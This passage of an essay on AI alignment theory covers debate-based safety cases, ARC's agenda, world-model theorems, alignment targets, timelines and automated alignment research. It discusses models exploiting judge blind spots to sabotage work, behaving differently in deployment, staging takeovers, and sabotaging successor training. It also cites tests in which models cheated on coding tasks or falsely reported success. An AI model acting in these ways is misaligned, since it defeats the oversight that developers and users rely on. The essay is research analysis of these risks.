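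Buhl and colleagues respond by continuing the judging during deployment, so that a model waiting for it to stop before misbehaving would never get the chance. In their safety case, every answer and action during deployment is subject to debate, and the developers retrain the models every k steps with the same reward as before. The developers also train a version of the model to assess the final research paper, hold n debates about the paper, and use it only if it passes all of them.

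This is a good defence against a model that relies on telling training from deployment, but it has gaps. If k is 1,000, a model that starts to sabotage its work could take hundreds of actions before retraining changes its weights. Repeating the final check helps against random errors, but a flaw the judge can't see will pass all n debates.

A model that knows of such a blind spot can sabotage its work even while the judge is checking it, and continued training would then reward the sabotage. The safety case leaves out high-stakes uses. For those, developers would need evidence from the model's internals about what it is going to do, which ARC is trying to provide.

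## Whether theory should start from trained networks or from ideal agents

ARC, singular learning theory and Simplex study trained networks. Agent foundations studies ideal agents, and debate theory studies a game between players. Each choice has a good argument for it, and theorists have begun to prove results that connect the three.

### The case for each starting point

Companies deploy trained networks. A theorem about an ideal agent applies to a network only if the network resembles that agent, and researchers can check this only by studying the network. In his 2026 post about returning to ARC, Christiano argues that people have nearly always managed to explain surprising results of other computations, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, and that networks differ from these computations only in complexity.

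Working with networks can also broaden a theory. Simplex's early results implied that a transformer's activations should lie within a probability simplex. Simplex (2025) later extended the theory to a wider class of computation, closer to quantum computation, in which belief states can fill other convex shapes.

The argument for starting from ideal agents is that researchers must know what a goal is before they can look for one. Suppose a probe finds a direction in a model's activations that is active whenever the model is about to copy files. The direction could represent a goal, a step towards some other goal, or a prediction of what the user will ask for next. More measurements will not show which it is until somebody has defined the difference. When asked how natural latents might lead to safety applications, Wentworth and Lorell replied that anyone trying to apply them directly to language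 models is probably "very deeply confused" about concepts, language and agency. They plan to work out the core of a theory of agency before applying it. Such a theory should also still apply if AI architectures change, whereas a finding about transformers might not.

The guarantees in debate theory depend on what the players can do and what they gain, so the theory needs neither an account of networks nor a definition of a goal. The guarantees would hold even for a network that nobody understands, as long as the players are close to equilibrium, and only experiments with networks can show whether they are.

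### A theorem about capable agents

The ideal-agent approach would be more convincing if it produced theorems that apply to any capable system, however it was built. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved one. It shows that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. They make four assumptions:

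- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, whose effects have fixed probabilities.
- The agent sees the full state and never acts at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach state s eventually" or "make s′ the next state", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

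If P is the true probability that a given action in state s leads to state s′, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.068. With n = 10,001, it is at most 0.0068. An agent that can pursue goals that long must have a model accurate to about 0.02, even if its success rate is only a tenth of the best possible.

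The recovery works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a drawer 30% of the time. A researcher tells it either to press a red button and then have the drawer open at most k times in 100 pulls, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. When k is 29 it presses blue, which has a 54% chance of success, and when k is 30 it presses red, which has a 55% chance. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the robot's behaviour reflects a probability of about 0.3, even though the robot never reported one.

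Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the red option could be that the drawer opens on the next pull, and the blue option that it stays shut for the next three. The chances are 30% and 34.3%, so an optimal robot chooses blue. If the blue option instead requires the drawer to stay shut for four pulls, its chance falls to 24% and the robot chooses red. An observer can tell from these two choices alone that the drawer's chance of opening on each pull is between 27.6% and 31.8%.

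Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, but the guarantee is weaker. For goals with 201 subgoals and the same P and δ as before, the error bound rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

The theorem guarantees little about rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error can be nearly five times P. For an outcome with a probability of one in a billion, the bound falls to P only if the agent can handle goals with more than 2 billion subgoals. The recovered model may therefore leave out the rare outcomes that make an action catastrophic. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

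Their experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method may therefore work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, although it was tested here only in a very small environment.

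For safety, the most serious limitation is that the researcher has to know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. If a model might be deceptive, researchers can be sure only of its behaviour. If the robot secretly prefers the red button for reasons of its own, the procedure will return a false probability for the drawer.

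### World models and belief states

The theorem's world model is a fixed set of rules about what leads to what, while Simplex's belief states are estimates of the current situation that change with every observation. An ideal card player who cannot see all the cards needs to know both how the game works and how likely the opponent is to hold an ace. The player uses the rules of the game to update that estimate by Bayes' rule.

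Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment, so it needs no belief state. Cifuentes removed this assumption and found that a near-optimal agent's choices must still reveal the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to hidden states and have no deadline. Wandering at random is then as good as any other plan, so only the first choice between the two options requires any knowledge. The agent can reach its goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

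Computational mechanics, the theory behind Simplex's work, deals only with observations. A predictor has to distinguish two histories only if they lead to different forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that keeping exactly these distinctions gives the smallest representation that allows accurate prediction. This representation would therefore omit a hidden difference that never affects any observation, but the theorem about agents could still require knowledge of that difference.

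Under both theories, a capable system must have certain information, but neither theory shows what goals the system pursues. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

### Whether belief states are natural latents

Belief states and natural latents both summarise what one part of the world reveals about another, so they might be the same variables. To compare them, take past and future observations as the two parts. An ideal predictor's belief state contains everything the past reveals about the future, so the two are independent given the belief state, which therefore meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell proved that any variable meeting this condition determines every variable that can be recovered from either part alone, so the belief state determines any natural latent that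 the past and future share.

The reverse is not generally true, because a natural latent must also be recoverable from the future alone. The belief state meets this condition for the machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Any long stretch of output shows where that machine is in its cycle, so after enough symbols the belief state is a natural latent. For Mess3, the exact belief depends on the details of the past, so somebody who saw only the later symbols could not reconstruct it.

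One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples suggests that natural latents may, in general, be the slow-changing part of belief states. In the example, one component of a system almost never changes over some period, while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. The lasting component is then approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period. In a novel, the language would be such a component, but whether a quotation mark is still open would not.

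No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Mohammadpour and Franke come closest in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026). They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on short sequences about a cause and its two effects, in random order. Each effect matched the cause with 70%, 80% or 90% probability, depending on which of three vocabularies the sequence used. In one vocabulary, the networks got no training in inferring the cause from both effects.

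The networks learned to do it anyway, although they were less confident than they should have been when the two effects agreed. Their activations contained a direction that represented belief about the cause. When the researchers pushed the activations along this direction, the predictions for the cause and the remaining effect changed together, about as Bayes' rule requires. If each effect matches its cause 80% of the time, for example, raising the probability of a cause from 50% to 80% should raise the probability of a matching effect to 68%. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network uses the belief.

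The cause in this experiment meets the mediation condition but falls far short of the redundancy condition. It carries one bit, and seeing one effect leaves 0.47 to 0.88 bits of it unknown. A network can therefore represent and use a belief about something that is not a natural latent, so finding a belief in a network does not guarantee that people have a matching concept. The cause also appeared in the sequences, so training directly rewarded the networks for predicting it. A better test would use causes that never appear in the sequences, some lasting and some brief, and check whether beliefs about the lasting ones translate more reliably between networks of different designs.

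Researchers would also have to distinguish, as Jerpelea does, the geometry of a belief, which is a set of probabilities, from the geometry of the values the belief is about. In the experiment with eight hidden directions arranged in a ring, the average activations for the eight directions at first formed a clear circle. This was partly an artefact, because the activations still reflected the previous direction, which was always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the circle disappeared from the two main axes, but a weaker ring remained, which accounted for 38% of the variation between the eight averages.

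The mathematics has gaps too. The translation theorem assumes that both minds make the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is not always robust when the predictions match only approximately. This matters because people would most want a translation from an AI that predicts better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a looser, noisy kind of natural latent exists, a strict one exists too, but they withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw.

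### What to align to

Suppose researchers knew everything a model represents and could predict everything it will do. They would still have to decide what it should do, which ARC's Mike Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. ARC's method needs a mathematically defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. No short set of rules captures morality well, so the best current plans leave the hard questions to somebody's later judgement. Winer describes them as a mix of two ideas:

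- **Corrigibility** means deferring to your future self. (Elsewhere the word usually means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off.)
- **Indirect normativity** means deferring to the model's guess about what some idealised future version of you would want.

Suppose an AI manages the savings of a woman who cannot decide whether to leave them to her children or to charity. A corrigible AI keeps both options open and asks her again next year. An AI following indirect normativity estimates what she would choose if she knew more and had thought it through, and acts on that estimate. Corrigibility helps little when a decision can't wait, and indirect normativity depends on the accuracy of the AI's estimate. Winer prefers a modest version in which the AI uses her current preferences to keep her safe and help her learn about the world, and leaves the hard questions to her future self.

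In either case the AI may be able to influence the answer. If it is rewarded when she approves, it could spend the year persuading her to want whatever is easiest to arrange. Winer therefore wants decoupled feedback, which rewards an AI for making the world better, as the user eventually judges it, but not for swaying that judgement. He suspects that ARC's tools could train a model towards either kind of target if they work at all, but says that ARC has not worked out how and could not test it for years.

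Agent foundations could help specify what an AI should be aligned to. Natural latents might identify what a word such as "diamond" refers to in an AI's model of the world, and Kosoy's proposed protocol is meant to learn a user's values. But the guarantee for natural latents covers only things that each part of the evidence reveals. In ARC's story about the vault, once a thief has tampered with the camera feed, it no longer reveals whether the diamond is there, so the guarantee doesn't apply in the one case the owners care about. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper argued more generally that people often care about things that ordinary sensors cannot determine.

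Debate offers a procedure for reaching a judgement. Two debaters could argue about what the woman would want if she were better informed, and the verdict would serve as the estimate that indirect normativity requires. Each debater would also gain by exposing the other's attempts to manipulate her. But both would be trying to influence the judge, so the feedback would not be fully decoupled.

### The objection that alignment is a relation

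A commenter on Christiano's post argued that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they mean, the context, and the consequences, rather than a property of the model alone. In this view, the model's weights determine what it computes, but there are endless ways to summarise that computation, and nothing inside the model determines which summaries matter to people.

Suppose two companies run identical copies of a model, and each tells its copy to delete old emails. This is routine at one company, but a court has ordered the other to keep the emails, and nobody has told the model. Only the first company gets what it needs, but the weights, input and output are the same at both, so no analysis of the model alone could distinguish the two cases.

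The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system concealed information or took an irreversible step without asking. But someone outside the model has to choose these properties, and the commenter thought narrowing the question this way leaves out what people care about most.

Christiano does not appear to have answered this comment directly. Another reader suggested that his research might show how a model will behave in new situations without defining what people should want from it. In replies to related questions, ARC partly agrees. It says it is starting with explanations of computations, where the questions have exact definitions, and will later move on to observable events. The hardest step is to refer to something hidden, such as the diamond, as the cause of what people observe. ARC has ideas about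 how to do this, but they are "far from a complete story".

Another reply from ARC's side suggests that the quantity being estimated could involve human judgment. Researchers could use an ARC estimator to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over, but its estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. This would not work if the AI could take over in a way that even an investigation would miss.

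ARC's plan does not depend on reading alignment from a model's computation alone, though the objection is right that nobody can do that. Winer lists a description of the model's inputs and a target as separate ingredients, and either could include the court order. He also gives the example of a model that has learned something people do not know: certain chemicals that improve refrigerators also destroy the ozone layer. ARC hopes its estimator would learn this fact during training and account for the damage in its forecast. It could do so only if somebody had already defined catastrophe broadly enough to include the loss of the ozone layer.

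How precise the target has to be depends on what it is for. The objection is strong for decisions that depend heavily on context, such as whether an AI should delete a folder or rewrite a contract. It is weaker for the disasters Winer has in mind, such as an AI staging a coup or sabotaging the training of its successor, which almost anyone would recognise as bad. A crude target might be enough to prevent these disasters, even if it were useless for decisions that depend on context.

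## Whether theory can be ready in time

None of the five approaches yet gives developers a method for making a frontier model safe, and some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Theorists hope to catch up by having AI do much of the research. AI has become very good at proving theorems, but it is less clear that it can choose the right ones to prove, and mistakes in that choice are hard to notice.

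### How much time there may be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They roughly mean AI that, used alone, a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

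Only three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. The forecasts then shifted mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Because the forecasts moved so far on such an uncertain estimate, they could also move back. The group has overestimated the pace of progress before. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

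Other forecasts vary widely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he expects superintelligence in two to three years but hopes it will take 10 or 20.

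As Mowshowitz points out, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail should the crucial events come later. All five approaches do badly by the first standard.

### ARC's single bet

Christiano's case for ARC starts from his estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, people will need another approach. He expects that slowing development would give them months or years rather than decades, much of which they would spend dealing with immediate threats. AI could help, but its conceptual work might still be too poor, or too hard for people to check quickly. He therefore wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

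He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks networks very likely have good explanations, but that there is a less than even chance that finding them is tractable. Success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

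That effect is small, though possibly large for a small organisation. Another attraction is that if ARC's approach doesn't work, Christiano sees a significant probability that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months and can move on to something else.

The time available now looks shorter than it did then. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He said the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. ARC might therefore need most of the remaining time just to learn whether its idea works.

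According to Patel's summary, Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If the approaches would all fail for the same reason, the chance of them all failing would be at least 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the 20–30% figure. The estimates may refer to different levels of capability, since controlling superintelligence is harder than getting as far as broadly superhuman AI. Or Christiano may have become more pessimistic.

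### Resolution's many bets

Resolution's founders say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed. They want to pursue many in parallel, so that success in any one would give developers more confidence before training a superintelligent system. The planned staff of 40 to 80 would work in largely autonomous teams, each with its own research director.

The founders give three reasons for putting these teams in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they can do so only about six times. AI companies may share their strongest models only with outsiders who have very good security, which is expensive for a small group. Automated research also needs a lot of computing power. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if it can show that AI can explore many research questions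 at once.

Irving would keep funding several lines of research even if time looked very short, because the first money spent on automating a line does more than later money. He also expects people to be arguing about timelines until perhaps a week before someone trains a superintelligent model, so there may be no clear moment to switch to a single line.

The case for a portfolio depends on how far its bets succeed or fail together. Suppose there are six bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

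1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

But every bet needs enough time. Suppose there is a one in three chance of having enough, and each bet then has a 30% chance of success. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

⅓ × (1 − 0.7⁶) ≈ 29%.

A large organisation also has drawbacks for the rest of the field. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may hire people who would otherwise have started their own groups. They do not plan to train researchers who need substantial mentoring, although they think new people are an important source of new ideas.

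### What AI can already do for theory

Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a computer can check a proof. The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

Recent results in mathematics support this. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The same month, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original was too long for anyone to read, but people could still trust it because Lean had checked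 it.

Proving theorems is therefore unlikely to remain the main bottleneck in alignment theory. GPT-6 Astra has already improved one of Kosoy and Pathak's regret bounds. But mathematicians settled the exact statements of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis decades ago, whereas alignment researchers are still looking for the right statements to prove.

A proof checker can't help much with judging whether a statement serves its purpose. Wentworth and Lorell found a fatal flaw in a proof about natural latents, which is the kind of error a checker would catch. By contrast, ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle was trivially true, and someone had to know what the principle was for to see the mistake. An AI could have proved it at once and a checker would have accepted the proof, but ARC would have learned nothing about networks from it.

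Resolution's founders agree that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that AI still lacks the judgement of the best human researchers. Irving hopes people will focus on definitions while AI tests conjectures, looks for counterexamples and writes proofs. He thinks the right definitions may be fairly shallow, because so few people have looked for them. If so, progress on a good model of a fast reasoner that relies on heuristics might take six months or a year. If alignment instead needs decades of deep theory, automation is much less likely to produce it in time.

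### Evidence on research judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well 20 models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of research judgement. Each model decided which experiments to run on eight AI research problems, and the same separate coding agent carried them out. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt.

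Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

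This is strong evidence that AI can direct experiments when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score the results. Jaffe and Sherburn picked tasks for their quick feedback and easily verified results. Some of ARC's goals are like this, such as estimating the accuracy of its 432-weight network more efficiently than sampling does. But ARC also requires the method to be mechanistic, a condition it has not formally defined. An AI that optimised accuracy alone might use some form of sampling, as the leading entries in the first phase of ARC's contest tended to do.

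Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has a similar name but tests something closer to choosing a problem. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for experimental safety research, and the model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. At first, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Anthropic then had the raters discuss their scores and kept the pairs on which they were confident. It estimates that researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

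When experts disagree this much, it is hard to train an AI to make such choices well, or to know whether it has learned to. Even if the AI agreed perfectly with the experts, that would show only that it shares their preferences, which may be wrong.

### Whether theory makes automated research safer

Resolution's founders argue that combining theory with experiments gives researchers two ways to filter out false progress. Suppose an AI proposes 100 ideas, of which 10 are right, and experiments let through all the right ideas and a fifth of the wrong ones. Then 28 ideas survive, and about 36% of them are right. If attempts to prove the survivors filter out errors independently and equally well, only about 14 remain and 74% are right.

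Now suppose that 9 of the 90 wrong ideas rest on a bad definition, such as a measure of honesty that leaves out misleading silence. These ideas can have a valid proof and an experiment that confirms it, because both use the same definition. About 22 ideas then survive both filters, and only 45% of them are right. The filters still help, but neither can detect most of the remaining errors.

Experiments can expose some bad definitions. Irving would like a simple mathematical model of training in which a network repeatedly learns from data it has generated. If the model did not reproduce known effects, such as a network passing on a trait through apparently unrelated data, researchers would know it left out something important. But this tests the model only against effects already seen in today's networks.

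### Errors that survive review

The most detailed argument against relying on automation is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Resolution founders Irving and Jacob Pfau. It argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that the next model is safe, even if they are not trying to sabotage the research.

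They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. If people train agents on these flawed judgements, the agents will learn to make errors that people don't notice. Reviewers may also struggle to catch mistakes that no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it.

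Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures are fairly easy to catch, but they expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks get harder.

Combining results is also difficult. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, and agents then produce ten papers, each with evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. If they all rely on the same untested assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 11%. Treating them as independent would therefore make researchers far too confident, even if no individual paper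 contained a mistake. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can write far more papers than people can review.

Theory could reduce this problem, because a proof makes its assumptions explicit and may replace many loosely related experiments, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions hold for a real network. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents to make such judgements well: scalable oversight, and training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill generalises. Both depend on problems that researchers in the five approaches are still trying to solve. For example, existing debate protocols cannot combine uncertain claims whose errors are correlated. Researchers will therefore need to make some progress on alignment before they can safely automate the rest.

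Irving also expects automation to help capabilities more reliably than alignment. Developers will notice and fix a weak model produced by a failed capabilities experiment, but they may not get another try if a superintelligent system turns out to be misaligned. Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI is not scheming.

### Slowing down

Several of these researchers think slowing AI development is more urgent than any research programme. MIRI moved from technical research to policy for this reason in 2024. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the November interview, Christiano argued that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system, and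 that the companies could then no longer risk slowing down if their own models became dangerous.

Irving says the right time to slow down is now, or was some time ago. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, might be enough, though he recognises it would be hard to get. He accepts that slower progress would have an economic cost, but expects existing models to support years of growth as people learn to use them.

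Having enough time may matter more than any one bet. In the earlier example of six bets, doubling the number of bets raises the chance of at least one success from 29% to 33%, while keeping six bets and doubling the chance of having enough time raises it to 59%. These figures are invented, but the same pattern will hold whenever lack of time is the main reason the bets fail together.

A pause would only delay the problem unless researchers had useful work to do in that time, and Christiano thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not even after dramatic evidence of danger. A pause could also make safer methods more practical. Irving thinks the algorithms that work for alignment may be 2 to 10 times slower than those that don't, a slowdown that companies in a race are unlikely to accept. Prover-estimator debate could be one of these slower algorithms because it requires extra training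 for one of the debaters.

Theory might also strengthen the case for slowing down. Irving wants Resolution to publish obstacles as readily as successes, as complexity theorists do, because clearly showing that alignment is hard would give people a reason for caution. The October 2026 limit on checking sensitive arguments is one such obstacle. It is a reason to distrust a company that relies on black-box human judgement to settle such arguments, but it does not prove that alignment is unachievable.
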